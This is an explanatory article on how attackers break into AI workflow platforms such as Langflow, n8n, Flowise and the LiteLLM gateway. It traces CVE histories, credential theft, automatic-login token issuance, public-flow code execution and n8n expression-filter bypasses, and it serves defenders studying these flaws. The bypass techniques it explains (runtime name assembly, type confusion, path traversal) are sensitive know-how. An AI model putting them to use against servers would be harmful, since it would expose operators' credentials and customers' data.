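# How Attackers Exploit AI Workflow Platforms, and How Defenders Trace and Detect Them

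## What are AI workflow platforms, and why do attackers want them?

An AI workflow platform is software for building and running AI applications by connecting ready-made blocks on a screen, often without writing code. Each block, or node, does one job, such as calling a language model, querying a database or running custom code. A set of connected nodes is a flow. Many flows now contain agents, which are language models that can call tools such as web search or database queries. Langflow, Flowise and n8n are among the best-known platforms. Companies often install a platform on their own server, which then needs a working login to every system its flows connect to.

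### A flow that answers customer email

Suppose a shop gets a lot of email asking where a parcel is. An employee opens the platform's editor in a web browser and places five nodes on a canvas. The first fetches new mail from the support inbox. The second asks a language model to find the order number in the text, the third looks up that number in the order database, and the fourth asks the model to draft a reply from the result. The fifth saves the draft for a person to check. The employee draws lines between the nodes and saves.

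The browser sends the drawing to the platform's server, which stores the flow in its own database as a graph: a list of nodes, the settings of each, and the connections between them. When an email comes in, the server works through the graph. It logs in to the mailbox, sends the text to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, gets back the order number, logs in to the order database, and returns to the provider for the draft. All of this has to work without a person present, so the server must hold every password and key in a form it can use on its own.

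| Credential | What it opens | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox password or token | The support inbox, old mail included | The platform's database, encrypted |
| Model provider's API key | The shop's paid account with the provider | The platform's database, the server's environment variables, or the stored flow |
| Order database login | Customers' names, addresses and purchases | The same places as the provider's key |
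| Login or API key for the platform itself | The editor and the flows | The employee's browser, or programs that call the flow |
| Encryption key | Every credential the platform has encrypted | A file or environment variable on the server |

An API key is a long secret string that a program presents instead of a username and password. Environment variables are settings that a program receives from the operating system when it starts.

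The platforms store all this slightly differently. Langflow users can keep keys for outside services as encrypted "global variables" or load them from the environment, according to Langflow's documentation page *API keys and authentication*. Keys can also be saved in the flow itself, unless the administrator turns on a setting that removes them. n8n generates a random encryption key at first launch, saves it in a folder on the server and encrypts credentials before storing them in its database, as n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains. Flowise also stores encrypted keys for outside services in its database so that many nodes can reuse them, according to Flowise's *v1.3.0 Migration Guide*.

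This kind of encryption helps against a thief who has only a copy of the database, but much less against someone who controls the server, where both the encrypted data and its key are usually accessible. Snyk's *Insufficiently Protected Credentials Affecting flowise package* (2026) describes a Flowise flaw that exposed encrypted credentials to logged-in users, and notes that an attacker who also gets the key file can decrypt all of them.

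### The platforms, and the gateways beside them

Langflow is an open-source platform written in Python. The database company DataStax bought it in April 2024, according to CRN Asia's *IBM to buy DataStax, expand Watsonx AI portfolio's data management capabilities*. IBM announced in February 2025 that it would buy DataStax, and DBTA's *IBM Officially Closes Acquisition of DataStax* reports that the deal closed, so IBM now publishes security bulletins for Langflow.

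Flowise, also open source, offers a similar drag-and-drop builder. Flowise dates its public launch to April 2023, and Workday (2025), a maker of personnel and finance software, announced in August 2025 that it had acquired the project. n8n, made by a company of the same name, began as a general automation tool, and its developers later added AI nodes. Customers can run n8n on their own servers or rent it as n8n Cloud, which the company hosts. Node-RED is the oldest of the four. Engineers at IBM created it in 2013 to connect devices and online services, and the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit for JavaScript projects, now hosts it. Node-RED predates current language models, but people add model calls to its flows like any other node.

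An AI gateway sits between applications and model providers and forwards requests. LiteLLM, the gateway that comes up most often in attack reports, doesn't hold workflows like the shop's. If the shop grows to ten teams using four providers, it can store the real provider keys only in LiteLLM and issue each team a "virtual key" with a spending limit. The email flow then sends its request with its virtual key, and the gateway forwards the request using the real one. This helps by removing the provider keys from the workflow server, but it also gathers them all on the gateway.

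### Why these servers attract attackers

Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's server over a network. In most web software, it is about the worst thing a bug can lead to, but workflow platforms run user-supplied code as part of their ordinary service. Langflow's *Security* describes the product's interface as an "IDE and code execution platform" (an IDE is a programmer's editor). It states that code written there has full access to the server process, the files and the network, and that Langflow does not isolate users of the same process from one another. A later page, *Block custom components*, describes settings that restrict custom code to administrators or forbid it altogether, but any code still allowed runs inside the server process.

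An attacker who gets past the login may therefore need no second flaw. Yash Gund and Sumith Maniath of Microsoft describe such a case in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026), involving another workflow system, Kestra. They judge that the intruder probably entered through a flaw that bypassed Kestra's login. The intruder then defined a workflow, as any user might, and used it to run shell commands.

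Attackers also want the keys these platforms hold. Wiz, a cloud security company, calls this "credential concentration" in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Its example is LiteLLM, where one gateway can hold keys for every provider it serves, and may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connect to internal services. The email flow has the same problem on a smaller scale. Whoever takes over its server can reach the inbox, the order database and the shop's account with the model provider without needing a flaw in any of them. If a second flow on the same server files invoices, the attacker can reach the accounting system too. After a year of added flows, a tool for drawing workflows may well be the most sensitive machine a company owns, though administrators rarely think of it that way.

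Both properties matter more when strangers can reach the server. By default, Langflow accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. People move it to a cloud server so that colleagues or customers can use their flows, and several of its features encourage this. The clearest example is the Shareable Playground. Langflow's *Test flows in the Playground* describes how the owner of a flow turns on sharing and sends someone a link. The recipient can then chat with the flow and see the results without installing anything or having an API key. If the shop shared a test version of its email flow this way, every message a visitor typed would run the flow on the shop's server with the shop's credentials.

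A visitor to a shared Playground gets only a chat window, and the developers offer the feature just for testing. But the link works only if the server is public, and the editor and programming interface are normally at the same address as the chat. The developers also warn administrators never to expose Langflow's ports directly to the internet without proper security measures, and recommend putting a separate server with its own login in front. Requiring a login for everything would shut out the anonymous visitors the Playground is meant for, so an administrator who wants both has to open the path to the chat and close the others, which is possible but easy to get wrong.

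Programs can also call a Langflow flow directly, websites can embed it as a chat widget, and other AI agents can use it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The widget's code has a slot for a Langflow API key, which carries all the privileges of the user who created it. On a public web page, anyone can read a key placed there. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Jonathan Reiter, Guillermo Menjivar and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck argue that this kind of sharing makes internet exposure more likely. This is plausible, but they infer it from the design and do not count how many servers are public for that reason.

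Weak logins also make these platforms easy to break into. Wiz lists Langflow and Flowise among the many AI tools that ship with no login required, which was a fair description for a long time but is now partly out of date. Langflow was open because of a setting called automatic login, which signs in every visitor to the editor as the server's chief administrator. From version 1.13 on, Langflow's official packages require a password by default. That change is very recent, since even version 1.12 came out only on 1 September 2026, according to Langflow (2026). Servers with the old setting written into a configuration file also keep it after upgrading.

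Flowise has had accounts with email and password since version 3.0.1; before that, administrators could choose whether to require a login. Flowise signs the tokens that prove a user has logged in, but it still uses default values to sign them if the administrator doesn't set custom secrets. Flowise's *Application* warns that this gives attackers a better chance of forging a valid token.

### Features, vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and stolen credentials

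Defenders need to distinguish between the causes of break-ins because each requires a different repair, but news reports tend to call every break-in a "hack" and every cause a "hole".

Langflow's code editor runs users' code by design, so no patch will remove that feature. A vulnerability is an error that lets someone do what the makers meant to prevent, and they can fix it by releasing a corrected version. Corgea's *Langflow* describes a vulnerability in which Langflow failed to check who owned a flow, so any logged-in user could read, change or delete other users' flows, including API keys that those flows held in plain text.

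In a misconfiguration, the software works as documented, but the administrator has set it up unsafely. In *September 18*, a post on a home energy monitoring forum, Paul warned that intruders were taking over Node-RED servers and installing cryptocurrency miners, programs that use the victim's computing power to earn money for the attacker. The advice was to set the administrator password that the Node-RED guide already described. Installing a newer version fixes a misconfiguration only if it also changes the unsafe setting.

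A stolen credential keeps working after the administrator patches or even wipes the server. In a LiteLLM intrusion that Gund and Maniath reconstructed from Microsoft's records of the server's activity, the attacker read the login for the gateway's database from the environment variables, then later used it to log in and copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys. This didn't require a flaw in the database. According to Langflow's documentation, a key deleted from the platform also stays valid at the outside service until someone revokes it there.

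The same behavior can move from one of these categories to another. Automatic login was a documented convenience in Langflow for years, though enabling it on a public server would have been called a misconfiguration. In July 2026 it became a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103. According to IBM's bulletin, anyone who could reach the server over a network could obtain an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without presenting any credentials. Because a vulnerability gets a public number and a list of affected versions, automated scanners can check for it. Switching off automatic login stops new anonymous sessions but does not end earlier ones, so a token that an attacker took in June may still give access to the server in December.

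### CVE numbers, severity scores and decoy servers

CVE-2026-9103 is a typical entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Each entry has a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, the type as missing authentication for a critical function, and the severity as 9.8 on the CVSS scale of 0 to 10. A CVSS score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login (a flaw that needs none is "unauthenticated"), and how much damage the attack does. It does not measure how often anyone attacks the flaw.

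KEV catalogs list "known exploited vulnerabilities". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the official one, and VulnCheck keeps a broader one. Reiter and colleagues list twelve Langflow flaws that had entered VulnCheck's catalog by 11 August 2026, and only six of them were also in CISA's. The flaw with the lowest severity score on the list, 8.4, was in both catalogs. Another flaw, with a score of 9.8, was missing from CISA's even though attackers had used it successfully against VulnCheck's own servers. A listing in either catalog is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but its absence from CISA's is only weak evidence that it is safe to ignore.

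The servers were decoys, also called honeypots or canaries, which researchers put on the internet to watch how attackers treat them. VulnCheck's were real, vulnerable copies of Langflow. Wiz ran decoys for Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM and several other AI tools over 90 days. Both companies sell products that defend against the attacks they describe, but a decoy records what an attacker did from the first request onward, which is hard to learn elsewhere. Decoys are a poor guide to how often real companies suffer the same attacks, because they have no business behind them and mostly catch people who attack whatever they find.

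Reiter and colleagues watched one intruder on their Langflow decoys run a program that collected credentials. Another mined cryptocurrency and then used the server to look for more victims.

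## Why has Langflow let strangers run code on its servers so many times?

The intruder who mined cryptocurrency on VulnCheck's decoy first got in through CVE-2025-3248, according to Reiter and colleagues. That flaw was in a function meant to check users' code for mistakes. Langflow's developers released a fix in March 2025, but over the next year and a half researchers kept reporting flaws that let outsiders run code, many of them in the same function or similar ones. Langflow takes Python code over the network and runs it inside the server process, so only the checks that developers place before that step can stop a stranger. Their patches mostly added or fixed such checks, one route at a time, and Langflow still ran the code inside the server process.

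### How a code checker came to run code

A user who writes a custom node wants to hear about mistakes before saving it. Langflow's editor therefore sends the code to the server, which looks for syntax errors and for imports that fail, as the security company SonicWall explains. (An import is a line that loads a library.)

Python can safely check a program for syntax errors by compiling it, which translates the text into instructions without running them. Langflow's checker also ran some of the code. According to Sunkavally (2025) in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, it picked out the imports and function definitions, loaded each library, and then executed each definition to see whether Python would accept it.

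Executing a Python function definition stores the function's instructions under a name for later use without running them, but Python evaluates some other parts of the definition right away. For example, if a function that writes a report uses today's date as a default value, Python looks up the date when it executes the definition, even if nobody ever asks for a report. Decorators, which are lines above a function that wrap it in another function, also run at this point. A default value can be any expression, so it can do far more than look up a date. Anyone who controlled the text of a definition could therefore run code on the server when the developers thought it was only checking for typos.

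The checker didn't require a login, so it accepted code from anyone who could reach the server, even where the administrator had set up passwords. Sunkavally, who works for the security company Horizon3.ai, noticed the problem within minutes of opening the source code and traced it back two years to Langflow's earliest versions. Version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required a login to use the checker, but the checker still executed the definitions.

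Sunkavally didn't object to that, because any logged-in Langflow user can run code anyway and gains almost nothing by abusing the checker. Heaslo questioned why Langflow distinguishes administrators from ordinary users at all. The article calls four earlier Langflow CVEs questionable on the same grounds, since they seemed to assume either a server without a login or an attacker who already had a login. This reasoning was sound as long as strangers could not log in. One of the four CVEs, CVE-2024-37014, appeared in VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws in August 2026.

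### Automatic login undid the first repair

Strangers could run code on a default installation because automatic login made every visitor an administrator, and administrators may use the code checker. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) gives this combination its own number, CVE-2026-9198. A stranger could get an administrator's token from the login function and then submit code to the checker without needing a password at either step.

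The login added in 1.3.0 therefore protected only servers whose administrators had turned off automatic login. Sunkavally believed that most servers on the internet had a login enabled, but gave no count. IBM lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 as affected, so a public server with default settings could still be attacked through the same function for about fifteen months after the first fix.

Version 1.10.1 finally changed the checker itself, after two other researchers reported that it still ran code from logged-in users. IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) credits Nikolas Null of the security company mnemonic with CVE-2026-7873, and IBM's *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) credits Kim SooHyun with CVE-2026-8481. The same change fixed both flaws. The checker now compiles the code without running it, which also breaks the chain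 in CVE-2026-9198, regardless of the state of the login. Vulners' earlier entry, *CVE-2026-6543 Authenticated Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Langflow Code Validation Endpoint*, covers the checker in Langflow Desktop, the version for personal computers, through release 1.8.4.

IBM scored the two flaws that require a login at 9.9 and the chain that requires none at 9.8. The two flaws scored higher because IBM judged that attackers could use them to harm systems beyond Langflow itself, which raises a CVSS score. Since Langflow lets its users run code on purpose, such high scores make more sense on servers where the administrator has restricted custom code. On those servers, a checker that executes whatever it receives defeats the restriction.

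IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* describes a way around the setting that reserves custom code for administrators. Langflow enforced the setting on the route for creating custom nodes, where it blocked ordinary users. But the route that builds a flow (prepares its nodes and starts it) also accepted nodes containing code, and it didn't check the setting.

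The "Python Interpreter" node had its own restriction, which was supposed to limit code to a list of approved libraries, by default only the math library. But Python adds its full set of built-in functions to any environment that doesn't explicitly exclude them, and the developers had not excluded them, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*. Some of those functions can load any library or open files. Automatic login again let people without accounts exploit the flaw.

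### Three numbers from early 2026

The details of CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-0770 are less clear. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) describes CVE-2026-0768 as a way to run Python code without logging in. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) places that flaw in the code checker and CVE-2026-0769 in the step that evaluates custom components, which are nodes containing the user's own code. In both cases, Langflow ran code from a caller it had not authenticated. Ferris says both flaws affect "earlier branches" of Langflow but does not name a fixed version.

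CVE-2026-0770 is also in the checker. Corgea's *Langflow affected by Remote Code Execution via validate_code() exec()* attributes it to how the checker handled the environment in which submitted code runs, and attackers didn't need to log in. Sources disagree about which versions are affected. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* lists 1.7.3 and earlier, while Vulners' *Langflow < 1.3.0* lists only versions before the release that added the login. If Vulners is right, CVE-2026-0770 is nearly a duplicate of CVE-2025-3248. AhnLab's range would make sense for servers with automatic login on, because later versions were just as open on those servers.

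VulnCheck's decoys also do not show whether CVE-2026-0769 works against Langflow 1.3.0 or later. In June 2026, Reiter and colleagues saw attackers use it to break into a decoy that had already been broken into through CVE-2025-3248 in April, so that decoy was probably running a release older than 1.3.0.

### Public flows, and a door that has to stay open

However, Langflow could not fix CVE-2026-33017 by requiring a login, because the flaw affected the route behind the Shareable Playground, which has to work for visitors without an account. A visitor's browser sends the server a stored flow's identifier and asks it to build that flow. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the request could also include flow data, which Langflow then used instead of the stored flow. Nodes contain Python code, so the caller could supply code this way, and Langflow ran it without a sandbox.

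Suppose the shop had shared its email flow. Visitors should have controlled only what they typed into the chat, but any of them could have replaced all five nodes. The researcher who found the flaw wrote on the technology site HackerNoon that an attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which shared chatbot links reveal. With automatic login on, an attacker could create a public flow instead of finding one. The researcher tried the attack six times on version 1.7.3, and it worked every time.

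The security company Kodem recommended that public flows run only from their stored form, never from data the caller supplies. Another security company, SentinelOne, reports that version 1.9.0 removed the optional data from the route. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists every earlier version as affected.

For a few weeks, administrators running Langflow 1.8.2 had good reason to believe they were protected, but that version was still vulnerable. Its release notes mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database at first listed 1.8.2 as the fixed version. The developers' own advisory named 1.9.0, which had not been released yet. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), writing for the security company JFrog in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, checked the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then ran a public exploit successfully against both the Python package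 and the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. The developers confirmed the finding and corrected the record. Version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, but GitLab's entry still listed no available solution in mid-May.

The repair in 1.9.0 may have been incomplete. The record for CVE-2026-48519 describes almost the same flaw, with the caller supplying the nodes' code on the same route, but lists 1.9.2 as the repaired version. Either the developers missed a way for caller-supplied code to get through, or somebody reported the old flaw again and the record has the wrong version. We can't tell which from the descriptions alone.

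Even running only stored flows was not enough, because a stored flow can contain a node that runs code. IBM's *Unauthenticated Server-Side RCE via PythonCodeStructuredTool in Public Flows* (2026) describes CVE-2026-10134, which has the maximum severity score of 10. The PythonCodeStructuredTool node lets a flow's owner write a Python tool for an agent. Langflow ran the tool's code while building the flow, and once a legitimate user had made such a flow public, any visitor could exploit the flaw. Version 1.10.0 fixed it.

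Langflow also has a guard that refuses public flows containing nodes that run code. The guard relies on a list of forbidden nodes, but the list omitted several kinds of agent that can execute code, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026). Version 1.10.2 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-13448. Langflow can also publish a flow for other AI agents to call, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* explains that the developers had not applied the guard there. That flaw, CVE-2026-19286, mattered only where an administrator had enabled the feature and someone had published an agent flow with no authentication. Version 1.11.2 fixed it.

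The same bulletin covers two ways for a logged-in user to get around the setting that forbids custom code. In one, Langflow filtered out changes to a node's code only in fields named exactly "code", although nodes can hold code in fields with other names.

### Sessions, uploads and the signing key

Some routes into Langflow began without any Python code, such as CVE-2025-34291, which began in a user's browser. After a user logs in to a site, the browser attaches proof of the session to each request it sends there. Browsers also stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses unless the second site allows it. Langflow allowed too much, so an attacker with no account could use a malicious web page to act through the session of a logged-in user who opened it. Reiter and colleagues list the flaw, with a severity of 9.4, as an origin validation error, meaning that the server failed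 to check which site a request came from.

IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), the bulletin for CVE-2026-9103, describes the same leniency. By default, Langflow accepted requests from any website together with the user's credentials, and IBM warns that a website could use this to steal an administrator's token from a visitor. In principle, this endangers even a server that only employees can reach, since an employee's browser can also open the malicious page. The flaw also suggests that the developers had not tightened every default after CVE-2025-34291.

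CVE-2026-5027 is a path traversal flaw in file uploads. A server normally saves an upload by adding the file's name to the path of a storage folder. If the name contains directions to another folder and the server doesn't check where the combined path leads, the server saves the file wherever the sender chose. An attacker can use this to replace a file that the server will later run, which allows remote code execution. Bansal notes in *Unauthenticated RCE Flaw in Langflow Actively Exploited, No Patch Available* that automatic login removed the need for an account here too.

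The history of a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-33309, explains much of why these problems recur. The developers had already dealt with unsafe file names once, under CVE-2025-68478, but their patch checked only names that arrived as part of a web address. An upload carries its file name in another part of the request, and the underlying storage code had no check of its own. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33309* calls the newer flaw a bypass of the earlier patch, with the root problem left unresolved. Version 1.9.0 contains a further fix, which may well cover CVE-2026-5027 too, but Bansal was still calling that flaw unpatched in June, two months after 1.9.0 came out.

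CVE-2026-33497 let strangers read files on the server but not write them. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that the route that delivers users' profile pictures failed to confine requests to the picture folder, so one request without a login could fetch any file Langflow could open. The most valuable was the key that signs logins, because anyone who has it can forge login tokens that Langflow accepts as real.

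Version 1.7.1 confined the route to its folder, and the developers tightened that restriction in 1.9.0. A stolen key still works after either upgrade, so CrowdSec tells administrators to replace the key after upgrading. The problem came back in August 2026 on the route for public flows, where a file parameter bypassed the existing check and again let strangers read files. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-18899, fixed in 1.11.2.

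CVE-2026-55255 is an authorization flaw. Langflow failed to check a caller's permissions, so a caller could access another user's object by supplying its identifier. IBM's August bulletin describes a flaw of the same type, CVE-2026-19294. Langflow's developers had replaced some old routes for building flows and added an ownership check to the new ones, but they left the old routes working without it. Any logged-in user could therefore run another user's private flow and read values stored in it.

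### The flaws of October and November 2026

Two of the critical flaws in the October news affect releases that were already about six months old. CVE-2026-105740, scored 9.9, lets logged-in users run commands on the server. Upgrading to 1.9.0, the April release, fixes it. Ferris describes CVE-2026-93674, scored 9.8, as a command injection in versions 1.5.0 through 1.9.0. In a command injection, the program passes a user's text to the operating system in a way that lets part of it run as a command. This flaw also requires a login, and it is "blind", meaning the attacker doesn't see the command's output.

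The four flaws fixed in version 1.13.0 matter more for anyone who had kept up with patches. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported in early November that Langflow released 1.13.0 on 22 October and IBM published its bulletin on 28 October. IBM lists every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 as affected. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, so an administrator who updated to the newest 1.12 release that day installed a version with all four flaws.

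Two of the four flaws can be exploited without an account and score 9.8: CVE-2026-93680, which lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186, which lets an attacker run code. IBM attributes one of the flaws in the bulletin to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". It also describes one as code execution through a request for the list of tools that a Langflow server offers over MCP. The Hacker News notes that IBM does not say whether turning off automatic login protects a server. A public test module for CVE-2026-93680 doesn't settle this, because its author tried it on a server with automatic login on.

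Attackers need an account to exploit the other two. CVE-2026-110192 exposes poorly protected credentials. CVE-2026-110193 is in the Agentic Assistant, a feature in which a language model writes nodes on request, and a user could get it to produce code that runs commands on the server. Langflow's *Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026), published in March, describes an earlier flaw in which the assistant executed the model's code during a step apparently meant only to validate it. The same mistake had caused CVE-2025-3248 in a different feature. The developers fixed the assistant's validation flaw in version 1.9.0.

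| Flaw | Cause | Login needed? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checker executed parts of the submitted code | No | 1.3.0 added a login; 1.10.1 stopped the execution |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Code checker executed submitted Python | No | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Langflow evaluated a caller's custom component | No | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Code checker mishandled the environment for submitted code | No | Disputed: 1.3.0, or later than 1.7.3 |
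| CVE-2026-7873, CVE-2026-8481 | Code checker still executed users' code | Yes | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Automatic login gave anyone an administrator's token | No | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login opened the code checker to strangers | No | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public route ran a flow supplied by the caller | No | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-48519 | Nearly the same description as CVE-2026-33017 | No | 1.9.2 |
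| CVE-2026-10134 | Public flows could contain a node that runs code | No | 1.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-13448 | Incomplete list of nodes forbidden in public flows | No | 1.10.2 |
| CVE-2026-19286 | Route for other agents lacked the public-flow guard | No | 1.11.2 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Another website could use a logged-in user's session | No, but a logged-in user must visit the page | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Uploaded file could land in any folder | Not with automatic login on | Unclear, possibly 1.9.0 |
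| CVE-2026-33309 | Upload bypassed an earlier file-name check | Yes | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Picture route could deliver the signing key | No | 1.7.1, strengthened in 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | No check on who owned the requested object | Unclear | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-105740 | Users could run commands on the server | Yes | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-93674 | Command injection | Yes | Later than 1.9.0 |
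| CVE-2026-93680 | Improper authentication | No | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Improper control of generated code | No | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Assistant produced code that runs commands | Yes | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110192 | Poorly protected credentials | Yes | 1.13.0 |

Langflow 1.13.0 matters most to administrators because it is the first release that fixes every flaw in the table whose fixed version is known.

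### Incomplete patches, or more people looking?

Langflow's list of flaws may be so long because its developers kept patching around one unsafe design. Alternatively, Langflow may be no worse than other young software, and more people may have searched it for flaws.

More people were certainly searching. IBM's bulletins from the summer of 2026 credit several unrelated researchers, including two who reported the same fault in the code checker. AI systems had also joined the search by then. In February, Levin (2026) announced in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* that depthfirst's AI system had found a way for strangers to run code through public flows. Levin also calls Langflow a nightmare of false positives for a standard security scanner. This is plausible because such a scanner raises an alarm wherever a program runs a user's code, and Langflow does that legitimately in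 many places. A tool that can work out which of those places a stranger can reach will find flaws that had been there for years.

Attention to Langflow also inflates the count of its flaws. At least seven CVE numbers in this section (CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0770, CVE-2026-6543, CVE-2026-7873, CVE-2026-8481 and CVE-2026-9198) concern the code checker, a single function that executed code it should only have read. IBM's publishing schedule distorts the count further. According to The Hacker News, IBM released records for 29 other Langflow flaws on 29 October, but that doesn't mean Langflow became much less safe that week.

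Newly reported flaws in old code would suggest that people are searching more, but the records are too imprecise to show how old most of the flaws are. Sunkavally traced the code checker to the earliest releases, but IBM lists 1.0.0 as the first affected version for nearly every flaw, apparently by default. For CVE-2026-93680, IBM lists 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, while the test module's author lists only 1.5.0 through 1.11.4.

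The location of the flaws is more telling, because many are right beside an earlier repair. Ordinary mistakes in a large product should be more scattered. CVE-2026-33309 bypassed a patch, CVE-2026-13448 was a gap in a guard, and CVE-2026-19286 was a route without that guard. IBM describes another August flaw, CVE-2026-18891, as an "incomplete fix of a prior remediation". The developers had listed the settings under which an MCP caller must present a key but left out the default one, so Langflow treated callers without a key as the chief administrator. OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) reports another incomplete list, this one of dangerous settings that Langflow should refuse when it starts an MCP tool.

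Some clustering of flaws would occur even with good patches, because researchers read patches and search the nearby code. But the code checker and the public-flow route were both under scrutiny in the same months, and the developers fixed them differently. In 1.10.1 they stopped the checker from executing code, and none of the later flaws in the table traces back to it. They let public flows keep running code and tried to list the nodes that must not do so. That guard had to be repaired in 1.10.2 and again in 1.11.2. If scrutiny alone explained the flaws, researchers should have kept finding them in the checker too.

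This is one comparison over about five months, and a checker that only compiles code may leave researchers nothing more to find, though the first explanation predicts roughly that. More searching explains the pace of 2026 and a good part of the CVE count, but not why the same mistake returned after a patch, which the incomplete patches do explain. "Incomplete patches" is a slightly unfair name for part of the problem, because the Agentic Assistant and the route for other agents were additional places where code could run, and each needed its own check. In Langflow, forgetting even one check can give a stranger control of the whole server.

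## Why do n8n's restrictions on user code keep being bypassed?

Unlike Langflow's developers, n8n's developers try to restrict what users' code can do. Someone with permission to edit flows (which n8n calls workflows) shouldn't be able to take control of the server. Since December 2025, researchers have repeatedly bypassed these restrictions, mostly by writing code in a form that n8n's filter didn't recognize.

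Most of the flaws are in expressions, which are short pieces of JavaScript that a user types into a node's settings. If the shop had built its email flow in n8n, the employee would type `{{ $json.email }}` into the recipient field, and the server would fill in the right address for each draft reply from the incoming data. Expressions can also do calculations or choose between two texts. n8n's *Expression engine* explains that the server evaluates expressions when a flow runs, and the editor evaluates them in the user's browser to show a preview.

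For years, n8n's server evaluated expressions inside its own process by default. JavaScript in such a process can normally read files and start other programs, so without a filter, anyone who could edit one flow could take the credentials of every other flow. Cohen (2026) warned in *n8n Sandbox Escape* that the danger was greater on n8n Cloud, where customers share infrastructure and one malicious user might have breached the whole platform.

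### Two repairs and two bypasses

n8n's filter had three layers in 2025, according to *n8n RCE(s)*, a post by the researcher who found CVE-2025-68613. Before evaluating an expression, n8n replaced dangerous objects, such as the one representing the server process, with harmless stand-ins. It then searched the text for one forbidden word. Finally, it parsed the expression into a syntax tree, a structured map of the code's parts, and compared the property names in it with a list of forbidden ones. (A property is a named part of an object, like the email address in a customer record.)

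Despite the stand-ins, a function written inside an expression could still reach the real process object because of how JavaScript sets a function's context. The blocklist didn't include the property names an attacker needed after that, so any user allowed to edit workflows could run commands on the server. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* lists versions from 0.211.0 as affected, with fixes in 1.120.4 and 1.121.1.

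The developers' fix gave functions of the kind the researcher had used a harmless context and added three names to the list of blocked names. The researcher bypassed both changes. The first covered only functions written out in full, and JavaScript can create functions in other ways. The list caught only names that appeared literally in the code, so a program could avoid it by assembling a name at runtime.

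The second repair was better designed because it made the filter check names at run time if it couldn't check them in advance. However, the developers had written a separate rule for JavaScript's shorthand for unpacking an object's properties into variables. That rule still treated names the filter couldn't work out as safe, so the researcher bypassed the filter again.

Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, describes a different flaw in the same filter. n8n's developers use TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare that a function accepts only text, and they declared this for the function that compared names with the list. But TypeScript checks declarations when developers build the program and then removes them, so an expression could still supply a value that wasn't text. That value matched no entry on the list,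 and JavaScript then converted it into the forbidden name.

CVE-2026-25049, published on 4 February 2026, covers both the researcher's bypasses and Staicu's. Versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 fix it, according to n8n's *Security Advisory*. Staicu lists ten n8n advisories from 4 February, five of them critical. AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory* adds CVE-2026-1470, another bypass of the expression filter, fixed in almost the same releases.

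To exploit CVE-2026-25049, an attacker needs an account with permission to create or modify flows, according to both n8n and the public record, as reproduced by GCVE (2026). Some reports wrongly say that no login is needed, and Staicu's article has "unauthenticated" in its subtitle but "authenticated" in its text. The mistake may arise because attackers can combine CVE-2026-25049 with Ni8mare, a separate flaw that can give someone without an account an administrator's session. An ordinary account is also enough to exploit CVE-2025-68613 (CVELogic, *CVE-2025-68613*).

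### Why the list stays incomplete

JavaScript offers many ways to do the same thing. A program can read a customer's email address by writing the property's name after a dot or as text in brackets, by assembling the name from pieces, or by unpacking the property into a variable. These all give the same result but produce different syntax trees, so a filter that checks the form of code needs a correct rule for every form and every combination of forms. Most JavaScript objects also lead, through their properties, to the function that turns text into running code, and an attacker needs only one unguarded path to that function.

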